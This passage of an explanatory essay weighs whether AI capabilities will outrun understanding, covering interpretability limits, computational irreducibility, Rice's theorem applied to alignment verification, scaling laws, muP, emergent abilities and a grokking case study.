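4. Researchers have already made progress, for instance by defining mathematically what makes one hypothesis simpler than another.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare understanding AI to understanding fire. Perhaps nobody will ever be able to predict which fragment of a log will become the first ember to float away, but people did learn what fire is and how to control it. Yudkowsky and Soares are less sure that large language models can be understood this way. A model may have no short, complete description, because the machinery behind one behaviour could be in a thousand places. They take this as a reason not to scale up a language model into a superintelligence, and deny that intelligence has to be so messy.

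Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that interpretability will catch up with capabilities at its current pace, partly because it has far fewer resources. They guess that in early 2025 it had about 0.1% as many people as capabilities work, and 0.01% as much money. Each new generation of models also brings a large jump in complexity.

One success shows how slow understanding a model can be. In late 2024, language models often answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, looked inside a small model and found strong activity usually associated with the 9/11 attacks, dates or Bible verses. When they suppressed the activity for dates and verses, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration but said the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program.

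The shortage of people and money is a good reason to expect slow progress, but people could fix it. Yudkowsky and Soares once urged a large foundation to spend a billion dollars on interpretability, but it did not. The growing complexity of models matters most if researchers have to start again with every release. If their tools still work on new models, much of the extra work is computing time.

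### Computational irreducibility

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, makes the most direct in-principle argument. A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can predict its outcome with less computation than the process itself takes. An astronomer can calculate an eclipse a century ahead without following the Moon day by day, but the only way to find out what an irreducible process does is to run it. Wolfram argues in *Can AI Solve Science?* that this limits every scientist and every AI, because predicting is also a computation, and it cannot always be more sophisticated than the process it predicts.

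In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Wolfram applied the idea to training. He replaced the neural network with a grid of black and white cells, in which each position followed one of two simple rules. To get a pattern that survived for exactly 50 steps, he changed the rule at one random position at a time and kept only the changes that did not make the result worse. This crude training worked, but most of the solutions followed no recognisable plan, although a person could solve the problem by putting the second rule in a single well-chosen position.

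Wolfram compares training to building a wall from stones that happen to be lying around. The wall's pattern has no explanation beyond which stones were available. He concludes that nobody should expect a "general narrative explanation" of what a machine learning system does.

Wolfram's experiment shows that training can produce a messy solution where a tidy one exists, but not that it always does. His grids were tiny and learned by random changes, whereas ordinary networks follow the gradient of the loss. He also judged by inspection that the solutions had no plan, and did not prove them irreducible. He also acknowledges that every irreducible system contains pockets of reducibility, which are aspects that people can predict with limited effort. The smooth loss curves during training may be one.

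In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for such pockets in the 256 simplest cellular automata. These are rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. For each automaton, they tried to group the cells into blocks and find a rule that predicts the blocks without following the cells. They succeeded for 240 of the 256.

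One of these, rule 146, produces patterns that look random. A cell will be black in the next row if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. Three black cells in a row can then come only from five black cells in the row before, so a solid black stretch loses one cell at each end at every step. Anyone can predict that a stretch of 101 cells will shrink to a single cell after 50 steps, without calculating the rest of the row. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells in threes and called a block black only if all three were black. After every three steps, a block is black if it and both neighbouring blocks were black before, and white otherwise.

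Irreducible detail can therefore coexist with simple laws at a larger scale, but some of those laws are useless. For rule 110, the only one of the 256 automata that anyone had proved irreducible, the predictable law that Israeli and Goldenfeld found was that every block turns white after one step. They tried and failed to find a larger-scale law for sixteen automata, including rule 30, which Wolfram often cites.

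Laws for averages, such as those of learning mechanics, can also miss the rare behaviour that people most need to predict. *The limited upside of interpretability*, an essay about advanced AI agents, argues that the most efficient way to predict such an agent is generally to run it in the exact environment where it will work. For predicting behaviour in new conditions, the essay places its hope in coarse models of the agent rather than fine detail about its internal activity.

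### Accurate explanations and short ones

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that some decisions of advanced AI will always be beyond explanation. He claims that for certain decisions, no explanation is both 100% accurate and comprehensible, which he calls unexplainability. He also claims incomprehensibility, meaning that for certain decisions, no person can completely understand any 100% accurate explanation.

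He gives the example of a lender whose network considers 100 facts about each applicant. A list of all the facts and their weights would be accurate but not very useful. An explanation that named only the top one or two would be clear but inaccurate, because the others also contributed to the decision.

Sometimes, however, two facts are enough to explain a decision. Suppose a lender adds up points and approves anyone who has at least 50. An applicant gets 80 points for income and savings, and the other 98 facts can remove at most 20 in total. Income and savings then fully explain the approval, although they do not explain the exact score. The same explanation would fail for an applicant who got 55 points from those two facts, because the other facts could bring the total below 50. A neural network does more than add points, so it is harder to establish how much the other facts could change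 the result, but a short explanation can still be completely accurate about a narrow question.

Yampolskiy also argues from data compression. There are eight strings of three binary digits and only seven shorter strings, counting the empty one, so no method can shorten all eight without losing information. The same is true at any length. This proves that some strings cannot be compressed, but not that a trained network is one of them. When Wolfram rounded the weights of a small network to a limited set of values, the network still worked, and he notes that large networks have also worked after such rounding. At least some of the detail in their weights is therefore unnecessary.

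Yampolskiy also argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that any consistent system of arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. He treats each decision as a mathematical conjecture and its explanation as a proof, and infers that some decisions have no explanation. He admits that translating a decision into a conjecture may not preserve its meaning. The analogy also does not address the real difficulty, which is that even a complete record of a network's calculation can be too long to understand.

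Yampolskiy's worry about the gap in intelligence is more persuasive. He expects some explanations from a superintelligence to be as far beyond the smartest person as quantum physics is beyond a small child. Deutsch thinks people could follow any such explanation with enough time and the right tools. Both could be right, because an explanation that takes a team 50 years to follow is understandable in principle but useless to someone who must decide this week.

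AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) makes a more practical version of the argument. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, while a paragraph fills less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture everything a model does, developers could probably have built a much smaller model. Shortening an explanation also tends to remove the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. This is a convincing case against short explanations of a whole model, but people may need only an answer to one question about it. The article also predicts progress from studying patterns of activity across many neurons.

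### Rice's theorem

The most mathematical in-principle argument uses a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It applies to any property that concerns what a program does, rather than how its code is written, and that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program has such a property.

The proof is short. Suppose that a checker could decide whether any given program will ever print a harmful message.

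1. Take any program M and an input for it.
2. Write a new program that runs M on that input in silence and prints a harmful message if M ever finishes.
3. Give the new program to the checker. It is harmful exactly when M finishes, so the checker has revealed whether M finishes.

Alan Turing had already proved that no procedure can decide this for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply Rice's theorem to show that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI system will always behave as intended. They stress the word "arbitrary", because some particular systems can be checked. A program that prints "hello" and stops, for example, is clearly harmless. An ordinary neural network with a fixed number of layers always finishes its calculation, so in principle a computer could test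 it on every input. Rice's theorem does not rule out testing the bank's cheque reader this way, but if it takes images of 28 by 28 black or white pixels, there are 2^784 possible images, or about 10^236, which is too many for any computer to test.

The theorem can apply again to AI agents, which run a model repeatedly until it has finished a task, because they may not be guaranteed to stop. Melo and colleagues propose limiting the number of steps, which makes an agent's behaviour checkable in principle, though perhaps not in practice.

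In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies that such limits are not enough for a system with general intelligence. A checker would still have to cover finite systems of every size, and a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950 rules out a general procedure for that. Gumbau Mezquita also assumes that a general system can rewrite itself, and proves that no procedure can decide in every case whether a safety property will survive the next change. But he accepts that someone could verify one fixed system at one moment. Developers could therefore check a system again after every change, provided the checks are practical and the system cannot change itself in between.

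Rice's theorem thus limits guarantees about all programs at once. It does not show that any particular model is opaque, just as the fact that some equations have no solution does not show that a given equation has none.

### A race with invented numbers

If a useful explanation is possible, the outrunning view depends on speed. Suppose, purely for illustration, that capability doubles every 6 months and understanding every 12. In a year, capability grows fourfold and understanding twofold, so the ratio between them doubles. Now suppose that research speeds up and understanding doubles every 4 months. It grows eightfold in a year, and the ratio halves. If c and u are the doubling times of capability and understanding in months, the ratio is multiplied each year by

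2^(12/c − 12/u)

The table starts both quantities at 1 and speeds up research after the third year.

| Year | Capability | Understanding | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 64 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 256 | 64 | 4 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 512 | 2 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 1 |

Understanding takes three years to catch up, and by then the systems are 64 times as capable as they were when research sped up. If AI caused research to speed up, it may speed up work on capabilities too. If capability then doubled every 3 months, the ratio of capability to understanding would again double every year.

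A growing ratio does not necessarily mean understanding comes too late. Suppose systems become dangerous when capability reaches 64, which takes three years at the original speeds. If managing them safely requires an understanding of 4, people will have it a year early, even though the ratio doubles every year. If it requires 16, they will have it a year late.

All of this assumes that people can measure understanding, but there is no agreed unit for it. One candidate is the share of a model's features that researchers have identified. A share cannot exceed 100%, so one that starts at 3% can double only five times and cannot keep growing like the numbers in the table. Other measures have no natural scale. Suppose one researcher gives understanding a score that doubles every year, and another uses the square of that score. Both scores put the years in the same order, but the squared score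 grows fourfold a year, as fast as capability, so understanding falls behind only on the first scale. Measures of capability can have the same problem.

Understanding has no standard unit, so published estimates of it are loose. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that interpretability is between 1/50 and 1/5,000 of the way to where it needs to be, a hundredfold range. They also write that it has not reached a thousandth of the understanding that Deep Blue's engineers had, and admit that they did not calculate this figure. People can still reject extreme claims. In 2023 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US President that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. Researchers at leading AI companies objected, and a partner at the firm later acknowledged that the claim was untrue.

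The lack of a unit of measurement undermines any claim that capability is growing some number of times faster than understanding. People can still test the claim that understanding will be late by checking whether researchers manage a particular job by a particular date.

### How to test the outrunning view

Researchers could measure in years how far understanding lags behind capabilities. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a fault and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. Researchers could turn this into a fixed standard, such as finding nine out of ten hidden faults by examining the inside of a model, and record the age of the most capable model for which they can meet it. If they could meet it in 2027 only for a model from 2024, and in 2030 only for a model from 2026, the lag would have grown from three years to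 four.

Someone who holds the outrunning view should expect the results on the left of this table.

| Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| The delay under a fixed standard grows, or stays too long to help with the models in use | Researchers meet the standard for the most capable models before release |
| The largest gains in capability come from more computation and from trial and error, and explanations follow later | Developers make a large gain by applying an explanation of what models have learned |
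| Researchers have to redo most of their work for each new generation of models | Tools for one generation work on the next with little change |
| Developers discover most serious faults from a model's behaviour after release | Developers find most serious faults by examining the model's inside before release |
| The shortest explanation that predicts a fixed share of a model's unusual decisions grows steadily with the size of the model | The length of that explanation levels off as models grow |

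The last row tests the in-principle argument, but only indirectly, because failing to find a short explanation does not prove that none exists. The other rows test the in-time argument.

Anthropic aims to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027, which gives one early test of whether understanding will arrive in time. If the company meets that goal for its most capable models, the argument that understanding will come too late will be much weaker. If it fails, Amodei could still be right that a scan will be possible by 2035, but people may already be relying on the systems he wanted to scan before they were used.

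## Can the results of training be predicted?

Training a leading model costs so much that developers want to predict the results before they start. They can predict one result, the loss, very well. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an accurate forecast of GPT-4's final loss, based on models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using the model's partial results, and measured the loss on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data.

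This is some of the best evidence for the explanation view, because the forecast could easily have been wrong. But people want a model that can repair a program or check a contract, and developers are much worse at forecasting such abilities than at forecasting loss.

### The scaling-law formula

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted this formula to the results:

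L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of weights, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. For example, a sentence that begins "She ordered a" could continue in many ways. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is that from its limited data.

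The exponents a and b determine how fast these terms shrink. If a is 0.34, doubling the number of weights cuts the second term by 21%, and halving that term takes 7.7 times as many weights. Each further improvement of the same size therefore requires a larger increase in weights than the last.

DeepMind used this research to design Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights that it trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Two years later, in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed the data from the original paper's plots and refitted the formula. The table shows both sets of constants and the loss each set predicts for Chinchilla.

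| | Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) | Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.8172 |
| A and a | 406.4 and 0.34 | 482.01 and 0.3478 |
| B and b | 410.7 and 0.28 | 2,085.43 and 0.3658 |
| Extra loss from limited size, A/N^a | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Extra loss from limited data, B/D^b | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.97 |

The predictions differ by less than 2%. Under both, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14%. But the part of the loss caused by limited data is more than twice as large with the original constants as with the revised ones, so the two sets imply different ways to spend a budget.

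Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so on a fixed computing budget a larger model has to train on less text. Calculus shows that the best split is where a times the second term equals b times the third. For Chinchilla, both products are about 0.028 with the revised constants, but they are 0.028 and 0.046 with the original ones. By the original constants, DeepMind should have used the same budget to train a smaller model on more text, with 32 billion weights and 3.0 trillion tokens. With the revised constants, the best split is 73 billion weights and 1.3 trillion tokens, close to what DeepMind used.

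Under the original constants, however, the smaller model would have improved the loss by only 0.007. The loss hardly changes near the best split, so a small error in the fit can greatly change the recommended split. Many sets of constants can also fit the same training runs about equally well. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) calls this the Rashomon effect, Breiman's name for the same problem in statistics.

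Besiroglu and colleagues found two causes of the discrepancy. The fitting program had stopped before reaching the best answer, and the published constants were rounded too much. For example, changing the exponent b from 0.28 to 0.285 would lower the data term from 0.163 to 0.142. They also found the original margins of error implausibly narrow. Margins that narrow would have required over 600,000 experiments, but Hoffmann and colleagues probably ran fewer than 500. The corrected formula agreed with two other methods in the original paper.

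Both sets of constants are now out of date. Each describes one family of models and one collection of text, so a developer with different data or a different architecture has to fit new ones. Chinchilla's practical advice, to train on about 20 tokens per weight, has lasted better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed that it holds up under changes to the original analysis. But that advice minimises only the compute used in training. Developers often train smaller models on much more text, because a small model takes less compute to run.

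Scaling laws can cover these models too. In a test with 104 small models, researchers predicted the loss of a model with 1.4 billion weights trained on 900 billion tokens, about 640 per weight. Their experiments took 300 times less computing power than the run they predicted.

Newer formulas also let model size and data interact, as Jared Kaplan and colleagues did in an influential 2020 paper on scaling laws. *Skaling* (2026) combines that idea with Chinchilla's exponents. When both formulas were fitted to only a sparse selection of training runs, the new formula's error on the most distant predictions was about a sixth of the Chinchilla formula's. With the full set of runs, it was only slightly more accurate at that distance. The new formula may therefore help most when a developer can afford only a few test runs.

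### Tuning a large model on a small one

A scaling law is useful only if the developer trains the large model about as well as the small ones. A learning rate that is too high can ruin a run, and nobody can afford to try twenty learning rates on the largest model. Developers can instead tune the settings on a small model and carry them over to the large one with the maximal update parametrisation, or muP, the method from the theory of infinitely wide networks.

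The method addresses a problem caused by a network's width, the number of units in each layer. Each unit adds up signals from all the units in the layer before. The weights are random at the start of training, which makes many of the signals cancel out. But a training step changes the weights in a coordinated way, so the effects of the changes add up.

Suppose a unit receives 100 inputs, all equal to 1, and a training step raises each of its weights by 0.001. The unit's output rises by 0.1. In a network 100 times as wide, the unit receives 10,000 inputs, and the same step raises its output by 10, which could wreck what the network has learned. If the developer divides the learning rate by 100, each weight rises by only 0.00001 and the output again rises by 0.1.

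In general, muP sets the learning rate to

η = η₀ × width^c

The developer finds η₀ by experiment on a small model and takes the exponent c from theory. In the example, c is −1, and other parts of the network have their own exponents. Simon and colleagues explain that if the exponents neither stop learning nor make it explode, then as the width grows, the network's features either freeze (lazy learning) or keep changing (rich learning). The muP exponents keep them changing.

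In *Tensor Programs V*, Greg Yang and colleagues (2022) tested the method by training language models of different widths on a collection of Wikipedia articles. With the usual settings, the best learning rate fell as the models became wider, so a rate tuned on a narrow model was too high for a wide one. With muP, the best rate stayed nearly the same. They then tuned a model with 40 million weights and used its settings for a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The larger model performed better than the published version, and the tuning took only 7% as much compute as the training.

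The theory still does not fully explain this success. It describes networks whose width approaches infinity, but a real network's width is far smaller than the size of its training set. The method works because the best settings stop changing at quite modest widths, and Simon and colleagues report only partial explanations of why they stop changing so soon.

Leading developers publish little about how they choose their settings, so it is hard to tell how many rely on muP. Several OpenAI researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, now the company's chief scientist, helped write the 2022 paper, so OpenAI has known the method from the beginning. When Meta released Llama 4 in 2025, it said it had used a technique called MetaP to set learning rates that carried over between models of different sizes. DeepSeek reported in 2024 that it had instead fitted a formula to the best learning rates of small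 models and used it to predict the best rates for larger ones. Imbue's statement that developers use muP for production-scale models is therefore plausible, but developers can also find settings for large models without relying on theory.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Developers cannot tell from an accurate forecast of the loss what a model will be able to do. An OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on that model's training, said that the test loss was predictable but lower loss brought greater intelligence in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways".

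*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) lists abilities that larger models had and smaller ones lacked, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 got almost no sums with three-digit numbers right, but accuracy rose steeply once the model reached 13 billion weights. If dangerous abilities appear in the same way, a developer might get no warning from its smaller models.

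Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring often creates the jump. Suppose a test gives credit for a five-digit answer only if every digit is right. If the model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all five right |
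|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 60% | 8% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 99% | 95% |

As the underlying skill rises from 50% to 70%, the model seems barely able to do the task. From 80% to 99%, the skill improves by about as much, but the model's score almost triples. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct sums, its arithmetic improved smoothly with size. They also found that more than 92% of the sudden abilities reported on BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, both harsh. In another experiment, they made image networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by deliberately choosing a harsh scoring rule.

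This is a strong objection to the idea that something mysterious happens inside the model at a certain size, but it is less reassuring to a developer. A bank that needs the full amount of a cheque can't use an answer with only four of the five digits correct, so for the bank the jump in the score is real. Developers also can't use a smooth curve as a warning unless they know in advance which quantity to track, and researchers usually find the smooth score after they have seen the jump.

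Scores on multiple-choice tests are also hard to predict because a model answers correctly only if it gives the right option a higher probability than any wrong one. Suppose a small model gives the right answer 10% and the most probable wrong answer 8%, while a larger model gives them 20% and 25%. The larger model predicts the correct answer better, so its loss on that answer is lower, but it gets the question wrong. To forecast its score, a developer also has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers will change.

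### Forecasting test scores from small models

OpenAI also tried to forecast GPT-4's ability. It used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power to predict how often GPT-4 would solve a set of short programming problems, and the forecast was accurate for most of them. But GPT-4 unexpectedly reversed the trend on a test where larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones.

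Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, forecast the test scores of two large models in two steps. They used model size and amount of data to predict the loss on a test's correct answers, then used that loss to predict the score. They fitted both steps to a "ladder" of small models that took 1% as much computing power as the large ones. On four multiple-choice tests, the forecasts were within two percentage points of the real scores. On four others, the average error was 6.9 points.

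The successful predictions may not be typical. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho examined published results on many tasks and found that performance followed a simple, predictable trend in only 39% of cases. In the others it jumped, levelled off, got worse or fluctuated. Averages over many tasks are easier to predict because some errors cancel out, but someone worried about one dangerous ability needs a forecast for that ability.

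Forecasts from small models can also go wrong because some training improvements depend on scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes methods that give little or no benefit in small models and a growing benefit in larger ones. In his invented example, a new architecture makes training 1.1 times as efficient at a small scale and 4 times as efficient with 100,000 times as much computing power. A developer who tested it only on small models might not bother to use it.

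Most of this work covers models straight after pre-training and uses tests that are fairly easy by 2026 standards. Leading models now also go through large amounts of reinforcement learning, which makes the loss a worse guide to ability.

### Did loss start falling faster in 2026?

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI released the losses of its models since GPT-3.5, measured after pre-training and before any later training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that most other techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. He wanted developers to compare their progress by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a loss of 1.97 has a perplexity of about 7, so it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

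METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, analysed the data for 13 models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, or 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability of the correct token rose by about 2% of its value each year at the old pace, and rises by about 17% at the new one.

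The exact figure depends on how one draws the trend. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's estimates range from four to ten times. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the way OpenAI measured the loss may have produced the shape of the curve. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the test set was small.

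It also mentions that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o in 2024, and may not have corrected for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would make progress before 2026 look slower than it was and the acceleration look larger. The change could not explain why the loss fell so quickly from one 2026 model to the next.

### Broken laws or different inputs?

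A scaling law predicts the loss from inputs such as computing power, not from the date. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wanted to see the same chart with computing power on the horizontal axis, which would test the law. If the 2026 models lay on the old curve but much further along it, the law would have held.

Steady growth in computing power would not have produced the acceleration. Under a scaling law, such growth makes a model's loss fall more and more slowly. If the avoidable part of the loss is 0.40 and each year's growth in computing power reduces it by 10%, it falls by 0.040 in the first year, 0.036 in the second and 0.032 in the third. For the loss to fall faster, developers must increase their inputs faster or improve how they train.

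If effective computing power (actual computing power multiplied by the gain from better methods) had been growing by 50% a year, a sevenfold acceleration would require it to grow about 17-fold a year, since 1.5⁷ is about 17. No company could sustain that for long by adding chips alone.

It could, however, happen briefly after a delay. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pre-training. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI solved its pre-training problems, applied its accumulated research and then used computing power it had been unable to use. Both numbers in METR's comparison would then result from the same interruption, which made progress look unusually slow before February and unusually fast afterwards.

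Anthropic's figures give this explanation some support. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat, and that Anthropic's acceleration in 2026 was less clear than OpenAI's. If the relation between computing power and loss had changed for everyone, Anthropic's curve should probably have bent as sharply as OpenAI's. However, the two companies used different test data, so their curves are only roughly comparable.

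Better data may have contributed too. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined training methods and collections of text from each year between 2019 and 2025. With the newer data, a small model needed a twelfth of the computing power to reach the same test scores. Newer methods made training a further 3.7 times as efficient. Over the six years, the efficiency gain from data averages about 50% a year. Such gains change the constants in the scaling-law formula, so a curve fitted to models trained on last year's data will be wrong for models trained on this year's.

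Most likely, the scaling laws still hold and OpenAI's inputs changed, but nobody outside the company can confirm this without the missing figures for computing power. The episode still shows that scaling laws alone are little help in predicting dates. In 2025, someone who extended OpenAI's trend by a year would have expected an improvement of 0.022, but the actual pace in 2026 was about seven times that. To predict when a model will reach a given loss, a forecaster has to guess how much money companies will spend and what their researchers will discover.

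### When loss and ability diverge

OpenAI's measurements also show that the loss can miss large gains in capability. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from models that reason before they answer. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

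The opposite happened in 2026. The loss began to fall much faster, but Techkoll reports that two indices combining many tests, one from METR and one from the research group Epoch AI, showed no matching change. METR tentatively suggests that models also differ in how well they use a longer written answer, which can raise test scores without changing the loss. A sudden improvement in the loss might then be hard to see in the overall score.

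*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong comments begun in 2024, includes a related observation about Epoch's index. The scores of the best models began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, when OpenAI's loss was almost flat. In 2026, the loss began to fall faster without a visible change in ability.

Even Kaplan, who helped discover scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, considers the loss an incomplete measure of a model's strength. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pre-training, but stresses that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

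Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much of recent progress lower loss does not explain. For 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, he predicted scores on Epoch's index from the underlying model's loss and the release date. Together, these accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, 52% of the 13.3 points a year by which the best such models improved overall. The results hardly changed when he measured the loss on web pages instead of code.

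Ivanov's formula suggests that ability follows regular trends even after reinforcement learning. But he fitted it to models that already existed, and it uses release date as a proxy for everything developers learned about later training in those 18 months. No one could have used the formula in January 2025 to predict what developers would learn.

Yudkowsky, quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, commented on OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. That is a little too strong, since OpenAI forecast GPT-4's programming scores, but it is fair for most of the abilities that matter in 2026, such as finding security flaws or proving new theorems.

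### The score for each view

Loss clearly supports the explanation view, because developers can predict it from runs that use much less compute, as long as they keep the data and methods the same. muP also partly supports the view, because researchers used theory to derive a formula that they had not found by trial and error.

But researchers mostly can't explain the loss they can predict. Simon and colleagues say that nobody yet knows why the loss follows a power law (a formula with a fixed exponent, like the terms in N and D) or what determines the exponent. They list several possible explanations, including the structure of the data, how networks pack many features into limited space, and details of the architecture and learning rule. Developers' forecasts, like the bank clerk's error rate, hold only while conditions stay the same, and developers change their data and methods with almost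 every model.

The evidence on abilities favors the view that capabilities will outrun understanding. Developers still learn much of what a leading model can do by building and testing it, and even a perfect forecast of its test scores would not predict unexpected behavior after training. This supports the claim that understanding will come too late. It gives little support to the claim that understanding is impossible in principle, because many sudden jumps in ability have smooth underlying trends, which suggest that abilities follow laws.

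Before training its next large model, a developer could publish the scores it expects the model to reach on a list of difficult tasks after all training, including reinforcement learning, with a margin of error for each. If the finished model's scores fell within most of those margins, and the same happened with the following model, the view that capabilities will outrun understanding would lose its advantage on this question.

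## Can the inside of a trained model be explained?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look inside trained networks to find out how they reach their answers, which forecasts of test scores cannot show. They have explained a few very small networks almost completely. In large language models, they can explain parts of how the model reaches some answers, and two leading teams no longer have a complete explanation as their main goal.

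### A network that learned to add on a clock

One of the small networks does modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks. Four hours after 11 is 3 o'clock, because the count starts again at 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, on which 100 + 30 = 17. They trained a one-layer transformer, a tiny version of the kind of network behind modern language models, on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

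The network quickly memorised those pairs but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success grokking. The network had never seen the other pairs, so it must have learned some method of adding.

Nanda and colleagues found the method by studying the weights. The network turns addition into rotation. Each hour on a 12-hour clock is 30°, so 11 is at 330° and 4 is at 120°. Together they make 450°, which is a full turn plus 90°, and 3 is at 90°. On the 113-hour clock, the network does the same thing with sines and cosines:

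1. It converts the numbers a and b into the sines and cosines of the angles wa and wb. Here w is k × 360°/113, and k is a whole number that the researchers call a frequency.
2. It combines these into the sine and cosine of the angle for the sum. For the cosine, the formula is cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) × cos(wb) − sin(wa) × sin(wb).
3. It gives every possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)). The right answer scores 1, the highest value a cosine can have.

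At a single frequency, a wrong answer can score almost as well as the right one. When k is 14, an answer that is eight too high scores 0.998. The network avoids this problem by adding the scores from five frequencies. The table weights the five equally, although the network's weights differ somewhat.

| Frequency k | Right answer | One too high | Eight too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
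| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| **Total** | **5** | **−1.97** | **1.40** |

A regular pattern in the weights could be a coincidence, so the researchers also tested their account by changing the network. When they removed any one of the five frequencies from the output, the loss rose sharply. When they removed everything except the five, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest of the output had been making the results slightly worse. They then replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with short formulas made of sines and cosines. The loss rose by 3% and the accuracy did not change.

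The explanation also accounts for the sudden jump. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network performed at each point in training when restricted to the five frequencies. By this measure, the new method developed gradually between about pass 1,400 and pass 9,400, while performance on unseen pairs hardly changed. The jump came afterwards, as training removed what was left of the memorised answers. The sudden ability therefore came from a gradual process, as Schaeffer and colleagues found for arithmetic in GPT-3. But the researchers could measure the method's growth only once they knew its finished form, and they could not predict when the jump would come.

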